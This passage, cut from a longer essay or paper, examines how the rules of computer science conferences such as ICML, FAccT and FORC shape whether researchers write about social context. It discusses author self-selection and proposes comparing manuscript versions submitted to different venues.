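| Constraint papers accepted | 27 | 3 |
| Fieldwork papers submitted | 10 | 90 |
| Fieldwork papers accepted | 3 | 27 |

Constraint papers make up 90% of one conference's programme and 10% of the other's. Yet both conferences treat constraint papers and other papers identically, and the field as a whole publishes equal numbers of each.

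However, authors may choose a venue because they know its rules. If the fieldworkers avoid the large conference because they expect rejection, its rules have affected their choice without any reviewer turning them down. That choice may also hurt their job prospects later, if employers value the large conference more.

One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents worried that FAccT might isolate people who care about values from the rest of computer science. In that case, FAccT could become more varied while ICML became narrower. Critics who looked only at ICML and defenders who looked only at FAccT would then reach opposite conclusions about whether the field was turning towards metrics.

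FORC is a useful test of whether researchers would write about society if they had more room. Most of its 2026 papers ran to about 20 pages, but the venue exists for mathematical work. Ten of the 22 titles mention privacy and only four mention fairness or equity, although the sponsor was the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness.

Following the same authors across venues would best separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who submits. Researchers often send a rejected manuscript to another conference, and FAccT now uses the online system OpenReview, as ICLR does. With the authors' permission, someone could compare the versions. If the student added a page on who recorded the labels before submitting to FAccT, and cut it before submitting to ICML, the venue would have changed the paper. If neither version had the page, a longer page limit and a sociologist on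 the panel were probably not enough to produce it.
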